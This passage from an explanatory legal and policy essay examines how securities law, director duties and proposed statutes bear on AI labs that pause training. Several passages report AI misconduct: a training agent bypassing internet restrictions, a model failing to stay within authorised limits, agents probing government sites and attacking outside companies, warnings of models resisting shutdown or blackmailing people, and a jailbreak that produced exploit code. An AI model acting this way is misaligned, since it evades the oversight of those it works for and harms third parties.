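The actual figure would almost certainly be lower than the upper bound. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price and saw the shares fall to $70 would have lost $41.50 per share but could claim only $13 per share.

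The company can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the error caused the fall in its share price. On 24 November Anthropic's shares lost 6.6% in a sell-off across AI stocks, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). Anthropic would cite the sell-off to argue that its prospectus did not cause the loss.

Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Slack Technologies v. Pirani (2023). Tracing becomes much harder once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares. Section 11 also does not cover the seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that bought 313 million non-voting shares privately at $83 each. They would have to rely on their contracts or on the rules against fraud.

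Settlements can be tiny by comparison. After Facebook raised $16 billion in 2012, its shares lost more than half their value within four months, but it settled the investors' case for $35 million in 2018. Even the full $14.7 billion would be about an eighth of what Anthropic raised from its public offering and private placement combined.

### Later statements and Rule 10b-5

Once a company has listed, most investor suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule covers misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, whether they appear in a quarterly report, an interview or a chief executive's essay. Investors must prove several more things under this rule than under section 11, so these suits are harder to win.

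Materiality works much as it does under section 11. Courts consider both the probability and the size of an uncertain event, so a one-in-five chance of a pause that would cost $10 billion could be material well before the board votes.

The investors must also show intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Their complaint must allege facts that make a guilty explanation at least as convincing as an innocent one. Plaintiffs often cite stock sales by executives before the bad news came out. Anthropic's seven co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Sales that small, less than 2% of each founder's holding, are weak evidence of intent to deceive.

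Reliance is easier to prove at a listed company, because courts presume that investors relied on the market price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so each investor would probably have to prove that a particular statement influenced their purchase, which would make a class action much harder to bring.

Finally, investors must connect their loss to the deception, usually by showing that the price fell when the truth came out. If the price rises on the news, they have little evidence that the deception caused their loss.

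In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes a statement misleading. A lab that has never discussed its training schedule can therefore stop training without announcing it and not violate that part of the rule, though it may still have to report the consequences in its regular SEC filings.

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. A listed company is generally safe if it labels a prediction as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Alphabet can rely on it when it gives a launch date on an earnings call, but Anthropic could not have done so if it had put a launch date for its next model in its prospectus. An older doctrine developed by judges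 does cover offerings, and under it specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Neither protects a false statement about the present, such as "training is on schedule" when it has stopped.

Suppose a lab halts training on 1 February, tells investors on 1 March that its next model is on schedule, and reveals the halt in April. Its shares fall 20%. The investors would have a strong claim, and a regulator's order to halt would not weaken it, because the statement on 1 March would still be false. If the lab had announced the halt on the day it began and been honest about the likely cost, the shares might have fallen just as far, but investors would have had no false statement to sue over.

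A company's main defence against a securities suit is therefore candid disclosure, which requires no new law. A published order would help a little, because the market would learn of the pause immediately and managers would have less chance to hide it.

In 2018 Alphabet found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data. It did not disclose the flaw, and it told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued. A federal appeals court revived much of their case in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By that standard, a lab that hid a dangerous model from investors would face more legal risk than one that announced a pause.

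Promises of caution can also mislead investors. If a lab told investors that it delayed every model that failed a certain test, then released one that had failed, they could sue after an accident. Courts tend to dismiss suits over vaguer statements, such as "we take safety seriously," because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people. Anthropic also said that a catastrophic accident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

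Several of the warnings concern slowing down. Anthropic said that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the company as saying it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". Together with the warning that Anthropic might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, these disclosures make it hard for a buyer of its shares to claim surprise when it holds back a model.

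The filing also lets investors estimate what a delay might cost. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could strain its cash and even lead to default. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. If that capacity stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion, though it could use much of the capacity to serve customers or test existing models.

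Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO prospectus was. A summary of the New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) called it "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". After a close reading, Thezvi thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Both could be right, since the filing can be franker than any earlier prospectus and still milder than Amodei's essays.

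Thezvi read the filing as close to a refusal to slow down alone. He concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but that the rest of Amodei's plan had to apply across the industry. He also took recursive self-improvement to be the core of the business plan, because Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals without it.

An investor could try to build a case on that reading, arguing that Anthropic had given the impression it would not slow down unless its rivals did, and that eleven days after trading began Amodei announced a delay by Anthropic alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A plaintiff's lawyer would quote those words to argue that the delay was material.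 The lawyer would also ask when Anthropic had decided on the delay, since a firm decision before 18 November might have belonged in the prospectus. Lotz does not say when the decision was made.

If the prospectus mentioned the delay, the claim would probably fail at once. If it did not, Anthropic could point to its general warnings, though these would help less if it had already decided to delay. It could also argue that spending six weeks on security is ordinary preparation, different from the industry-wide slowdown it had declined to begin alone. Investors who kept their shares until 3 December had gained money, so they would have no damages to recover under section 11.

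The company would have more trouble defending a much longer delay. Investors who had read that Anthropic must achieve recursive self-improvement to stay competitive might not expect it to stop trying for a year. Amodei has since made that possibility plainer, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. People who bought shares after 30 November could have read those statements.

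### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work during the year without a law that required it.

| Company | Date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Restarted 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
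| OpenAI | Announced by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date given |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August pauses, which OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* (2026), followed the attack on Hugging Face. They affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

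The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

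The following week, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision applied to one version of the model, and thezvi, writing about Anthropic's filing, was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz also reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier"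 before using it in research to improve later models.

These episodes show that a lab can stop valuable work without a legal order, at least briefly. They are a poor guide to a pause of a year or more. The companies kept selling their existing models throughout, so the pauses did not cut off revenue. Thezvi even thought that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when OpenAI was stopping and restarting its training.

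Because outside stockholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, its delay is also no guide to how a board would behave if they could.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the length of a pause or the reason for it. A company chooses when to announce a pause, and it could claim to have paused out of caution when it was short of chips or a training run had failed. The conflicting accounts of OpenAI's September pause show how little the public can check. Evaluators with employee-level access could confirm the dates if their agreements with the lab allowed them to publish their findings.

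### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day to match the indexes they follow, so the rise is not evidence that investors welcomed the news, and a six-week delay is unlikely to raise a company's value by that much. The shares may also have been recovering from a sharp fall the week before. Still, any selling prompted by the delay was too small to outweigh the buying.

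Forced buying by index funds matters more than usual for Anthropic's stock because the public offering covered only about 6% of the company. JPMorgan expects these funds to need about $12.7 billion of the shares when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. But such buying does not always raise a stock's price. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the same index in July, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

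OpenAI has no public share price, but it could still raise money after its pauses. Nairametrics reported on 7 November that the company had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Those investors may have expected the pauses to end soon. Altman said OpenAI had put off its own listing to deal with safety concerns, so for now it does not have to describe an open-ended pause in a prospectus.

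A search on 4 December 2026 found no investor suit over a slowdown at any of the five labs. The closest result was a law firm's notice of 21 July, Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter's *Securities Fraud Investigation Into Alphabet Inc. (GOOG) Continues* (2026), which invited Alphabet stockholders who had lost money to contact the firm. Law firms publish such notices to find clients, and many never lead to a suit.

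Anthropic had been listed for only two weeks, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of suits against it. Under section 11, buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered an error or should have discovered it, and within three years of the offering. Anthropic could therefore face a suit over its prospectus as late as November 2029.

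## What a binding rule or order changes for directors

Directors who pause already face little legal risk, at least in Delaware, so a binding rule would add little protection for them. It would change much more for directors who want to keep training a model, because that would no longer be a business judgment if the law forbade it.

### The duty to obey the law

Delaware charters companies only for lawful business, and its courts treat this as a limit on what directors may do for profit. The leading case, In re Massey Energy (2011), followed an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine that killed 29 miners. Stockholders accused the directors of letting the company break mine-safety rules because production paid better than compliance. The judge, Leo Strine, refused to block the company's sale to a competitor, but he thought the claim against the directors would probably survive a motion to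 dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors who knowingly have a company break the law for profit are disloyal to it, even if they do it to benefit stockholders.

A federal appeals court had applied a similar idea in 1974, after AT&T failed to collect about $1.5 million that the Democratic National Committee owed it. Stockholders called the uncollected debt an illegal campaign contribution. The court held that if the stockholders were right, the business judgment rule would not protect the directors, even if they had good commercial reasons for not collecting.

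The size of the penalty makes no difference to this duty. Suppose a law required a six-month halt in training, the halt would cost a lab $10 billion in revenue, and the fine for ignoring it was $1 million. The lab's directors could not choose to break the law and pay the fine, even though that would be more profitable, and exculpation would not protect them if they did. Stockholders would still have to show that the violation harmed the company, for instance through lost contracts or a regulator's later demands.

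The violation must be knowing, so the wording of the rule matters. A board may act on a reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and it may challenge a rule in court. If a statute banned training runs above a stated amount of computing power, directors could hardly claim to have misunderstood it. But if it banned models that pose "unacceptable risk", they could plausibly argue that their models did not, until a regulator told them otherwise.

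A binding rule or order makes the legal position very simple for directors who obey it, because a stockholder who sued them over the lost revenue would have to argue that they should have broken the law. The directors' motives would also stop mattering, so this protection would help the boards of Meta and Alphabet more than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose directors can already cite their companies' public benefit.

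The duty would also apply to SpaceX, because knowingly breaking the law is one of the few grounds on which Texas still lets stockholders challenge a board's decision.

### Directors who ignore the warnings

Directors can also be disloyal by failing, in bad faith, to monitor legal or safety risks. A claim that they did so is called an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it paid doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also warned that an oversight claim was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

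Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in Stone v. Ritter (2006), after AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Stockholders must show either that the directors set up no reporting system or that they consciously failed to monitor the one they had. The court treated both failures as disloyalty, so exculpation does not cover them. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and the stockholders could not show that the directors knew it was failing.

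Two later cases went better for stockholders. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. Inspectors visited Blue Bell's plants and managers followed some food-safety rules, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. In the Boeing case (2021), the Court of Chancery let stockholders sue over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, even though federal regulators had certified the aircraft. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

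A board with even a flawed oversight system usually wins in court. *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), an article by the American law firm Frantz Ward, compares two recent cases. The directors of SolarWinds, a software company that was hacked, had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which met and received briefings but did not report to the full board before the attack. The judge found no bad faith and dismissed the suit in 2022. In 2025 a claim went ahead against the directors of a drug company where violations of the Food and Drug Administration's rules had accumulated for five years. The company had no committee for compliance with those rules and no process for showing the directors the agency's warning letters.

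Another difference is that the drug company had violated binding rules, while SolarWinds' stockholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. Much of what could go wrong with a frontier model is still closer to the SolarWinds case, because few laws specify what a lab must do about a dangerous model. A statute on model safety would make such failures more like the drug company's case.

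Suppose a lab's safety team tells the board that the lab's AI agents have attacked outside companies, and the board carries on without discussing it. Stockholders could already bring an oversight claim if the company was harmed as a result, and they would cite Boeing. The claim would be much stronger if a statute had required the lab to stop after such an attack, because the directors would have known about both the attack and the duty to stop. Without such a statute, a board that discussed the report and chose to continue would probably not be liable, even if it chose badly.

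### Four ways to write the rule

Not every law about dangerous models would require a pause, and the cover it gave would depend on its design.

A mandate to stop protects directors the most. If a law forbids training above a certain level of capability, the board has to justify to stockholders only how it complied. But the mandate protects only the pause it requires. If directors wait a year when the law requires 60 days, the other ten months are a voluntary choice, and the business judgment rule applies to that choice.

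If a rule requires prior approval, the company must wait until a regulator agrees, so no stockholder can blame the board for waiting. Approval could then make caution harder, because if the regulator clears a model that the directors still distrust, investors will ask why the company is turning down sales that the government has allowed. The directors could still refuse to release the model and would probably win a suit over it, but they would have lost their best argument, that the law required them to wait. Approval also would not protect them if they released the model while ignoring their own engineers, as Boeing's directors discovered.

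A safe harbour for companies that pause would block suits over the pause but leave the choice with the board, so it would put no pressure on a board that preferred to race. For an ordinary Delaware corporation, it would mainly let directors admit to an unselfish motive. About thirty American states have statutes that let directors weigh the interests of employees, customers or communities. Delaware has none for ordinary corporations, although its public benefit corporation (PBC) law has much the same effect. Since 2020, an ordinary Delaware corporation has been able to become a PBC by a simple majority vote, so Meta's board and Zuckerberg could probably arrange this protection without any new law.

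The last design legally requires a company to follow the safety policy it wrote and published, and penalizes it for violations. Directors who pause because the policy requires it are obeying the law, but they or their successors may be free to change the policy.

| Design | Suit for pausing | Suit for carrying on | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to stop | Almost hopeless | Strong, if the breach was knowing | Legislature or regulator |
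| Prior approval | Almost hopeless before approval, weak afterwards | Strong without approval | Regulator |
| Safe harbour | Barred by statute | Weak | Board |
| Duty to follow own policy | Almost hopeless while the policy applies | Strong, unless the board changes the policy first | Board |

### What current laws can stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the last of these designs. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Act gives no official the power to halt a training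 run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law, though the Act requires faster incident reporting and sets higher fines for repeat violations. Even the original ban covered only release, so a company could have kept training the model.

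The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a transparency bill. Transparency can expose a company that hides danger, but a duty to disclose doesn't require the company to stop development.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on releases. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, though the Commission interprets the duties on the most capable models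 as applying throughout their development. A lab ordered to withdraw a model from Europe could plausibly keep training it in America.

The Act's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a pause in training. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission can dispute its assessment. A signatory that kept training after finding the risk unacceptable would have a weak defence. Its defence would be better if it had never made that finding, which gives it a reason not to examine the risk too closely.

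None of these laws clearly gives officials the power to order an American lab to stop training. However, a lab can write its own stopping condition into the framework that SB 53 requires.

### Can a lab write its own cover under SB 53?

Suppose a lab's framework states that if a model attacks a system outside its test environment, the company will stop training it until an outside evaluator confirms a fix. A month later, the model attacks such a system. The board now has a legal duty to stop, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. If the directors knowingly continued, they would be breaking California law, and Massey would apply even though the company's fine is capped at $1 million per violation.

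But the board has a third choice, which is to change the framework. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not require the state's consent or a waiting period. The board could delete the condition after the attack and resume training, provided it was open about what it had done and had not misled anyone.

A stopping condition therefore protects a board against stockholders who sue, but less so against the founders, employees and partners who can press it to rewrite the policy. Directors have more reason to fear this second group. Having to explain the change in public would deter some boards, but Anthropic removed a pause pledge from its safety policy in February 2026.

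A lab that wanted to bind itself could make the condition harder to change. For example, Anthropic could amend its charter to require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent for any change to the condition. If directors wanted to resume, SB 53 would make them follow the old condition until the trustees agreed to change it. SB 53 doesn't itself make the condition hard to change, so that protection would depend on the charter, and whoever has the power to amend the charter could remove it.

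Labs have a reason not to try this, since firm promises create more legal risk than vague ones. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A company may keep two documents for a legitimate reason, such as wanting to experiment with its policy without risking a fine for every change. But the promises in its own safety policy do not become legal duties under SB 53, so they give directors less cover.

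### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei proposed much stronger rules in his essay of 30 November. His five principles would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of the details.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
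2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give independent evaluators access much like an employee's.
4. A much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
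5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. The agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

The second and fifth principles include a power to compel a pause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked in June for an agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk. The November version goes further by explicitly covering training. Directors would have the clearest protection once the agency had issued an order. Until then, they would have to judge for themselves whether a risk was unacceptable.

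The fourth principle would be easier to apply, because a waiting period is easy to measure. It would slow the loop in which each model helps to make its successor, though companies could keep training. Suppose a lab produced a much more capable model every 120 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each one out of capability research for half to three-quarters of its time as the newest model. This wait would be four to six times as long as the 14-day one that Anthropic is testing on itself. The hard part would be separating safety work from capability research, because a tool that makes training more reliable often makes it faster too.

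Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. For now, then, its directors follow them by choice. Not everyone thinks his proposals are strict enough. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write the requirements so that a reluctant company could not game them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

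On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. They proposed no means of enforcement, so the post would not change a director's legal position. OpenAI had been more specific in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates that a model must pass before deployment. Such gates resemble prior approval, but they would apply to release rather than training.

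The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in late September, is the proposal that would most plainly force a pause. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above that level in 2023, so the bill would cover practically every frontier model. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's authorisation.

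Its penalties would worry directors far more than a fine on the company. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that the company could lose its authorisation to operate. Recklessness is a lower standard than the knowing violation in Massey, and a director could meet it by ignoring an obvious risk that the company was breaking the law.

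The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, and the definition might cause trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. A cautious board might conclude that one of its existing models already fell under the first definition but not the second. Because the penalty is prison, directors would probably avoid developing systems that came close to the definition, so the ban would in practice stop more than its text required.

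The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances have improved somewhat since then. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI development to top the agenda on the first day. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan prefers an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

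Sponsors must reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. MeriTalk reports that Trump has said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", though Sanders told McQue that the president "changes his mind every day". A federal law that compels a pause is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or in response to an accident.

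### Orders against named companies

Courts and agencies can stop a company without a new statute. The federal government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. According to Frantz Ward, the government pulled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 within hours and kept them offline for 18 days. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Frantz Ward does not name the agency responsible, but it was most likely the Commerce Department, which usually administers export controls on commercial technology.

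Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks before his administration stopped one company's models. The order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, The Standard reports. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have since introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down, throttle or suspend a model during a loss of control. They cited the suspension as a precedent in their press release.

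Anthropic's stockholders could not reasonably have blamed its directors for complying with the suspension. But it applied only to Anthropic's models, so competitors could keep selling theirs. It took the models away from customers but did not require Anthropic to stop training their successors.

Several plaintiffs now want judges to go further. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and claims about ChatGPT's safety. In September he asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned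 with human values.

If a judge granted either request, OpenAI's directors would have to obey even if they thought the judge was wrong, unless a higher court suspended or overturned the order. Disobedience would be contempt of court as well as disloyalty. The states' wording would be hard to comply with because there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. Florida's condition, that an overseer be in place, is easier to check.

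OpenAI answered Florida's motion by noting that it had already paused training of its most capable models. A spokesman added that policies should "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but the objection is sound, because Florida's order could protect the company's board from investors while Anthropic and Google took its customers.

A lab that wanted to pause could use such a suit to gain legal protection for doing so. It could settle with the state by promising to stop training until an overseer approved, and ask the judge to enter the agreement as a consent judgment. The directors would then be under a court order, which a later board could not simply rewrite the way it could rewrite a framework under SB 53. No lab is known to have tried this, and competitors would still be free to keep training.

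On 12 November four nonprofits sued all five labs in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an order to stop them from developing and releasing new models, Common Dreams reports. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the labs are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the public. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings and of incidents in which agents escaped their controls. Disclosures that help a lab defend itself against investors can therefore also help plaintiffs who want to shut it down.

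The nonprofits' suit would deal with domestic competition better than Florida's, though even a complete freeze would not bind a lab in China. The nonprofits will struggle to win. Judges rarely halt an industry's research because of harm that might happen later, and they may decide that a choice this large belongs to the legislature. The nonprofits also need to show that they themselves lost money or property. Under a 2023 decision by California's Supreme Court, an organisation can meet that test by diverting staff or funds to fight the practice it is challenging. A narrower order, perhaps one requiring better containment of the agents that have already attacked outsiders, is more likely than a freeze.

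### Injury suits and rules that do not last

A binding rule protects directors from investors who wanted the company to go faster, but it usually does not protect the company from people its models hurt. American courts generally treat regulation as a minimum, so a company can satisfy every rule and still be negligent.

In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $6.7 million to a musician who lost her forearm after a drug injection, although federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. A year earlier, in Riegel v. Medtronic, the Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter because Congress had expressly displaced conflicting state requirements for such devices. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. An AI statute could include it, but Amodei does not want that. He would let states impose stricter safety rules in most areas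 and would keep companies liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI regulation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Legal cover may not extend to a lab's contracts either. A law against training a new model would often excuse the lab from delivering that model to a customer. But it would probably not excuse the lab from paying for computing capacity, because paying for idle chips would still be legal.

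Rules can also be revoked or challenged in court. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to reporting duties for companies that trained very large models, and President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An agency that ordered a pause under a broadly worded statute would face legal challenges too, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

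Directors who obeyed a rule would remain protected for the time it applied, even if a court later struck it down. If they continued the pause afterwards, it would be voluntary, and they would need their own reasons for it. A prudent board would record those reasons in its minutes while the rule was still in force.

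## Why one company's restraint may not hold

A board that pauses has little to fear from investors, so the case for a binding rule depends mainly on competition. The argument is that a lab that slows down alone loses customers, staff and funding to labs that carry on, while the technology advances almost as fast without it. Pausing would badly hurt the lab and make nobody much safer unless a law also restrained its rivals.

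### Two labs, with and without a fine

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a simple way to test this. Suppose two labs must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The points in the table represent everything a lab cares about, including its profits and its own losses in a disaster. Lab A's points come first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
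|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| Lab A races | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both labs would rather pause together than race together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 9 points by racing and 6 by pausing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 points each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to pause would not help, because each lab would gain 3 points by breaking it.

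Suppose a law makes the pause compulsory. Regulators catch a lab that races with probability q and fine it F, so the average fine for racing is qF. Since racing gains a lab 3 points whatever the other lab does, pausing becomes the better choice for both labs once qF exceeds 3. The fine must therefore exceed 3 if regulators catch every violation, or 30 if they catch one in ten. When the rule works, neither lab is fined and each gets 6 points instead of 4, so a lab could sensibly ask the government for such a law.

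A safe harbour would help only if it let the labs sign a contract with penalties that a court would enforce, because permission to pause would not by itself change any number in the table.

### When assurance is enough

The result changes if a lone racer gets 5 points instead of 9. The payoff might be lower because racing could cause a disaster that ruins the racer too, or because customers would avoid a lab that ignored a pause everyone else was keeping.

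| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, so a joint pause is stable without any fine. Joint racing is also stable, because a lab that expects its rival to race gets 4 points by racing and only 1 by pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

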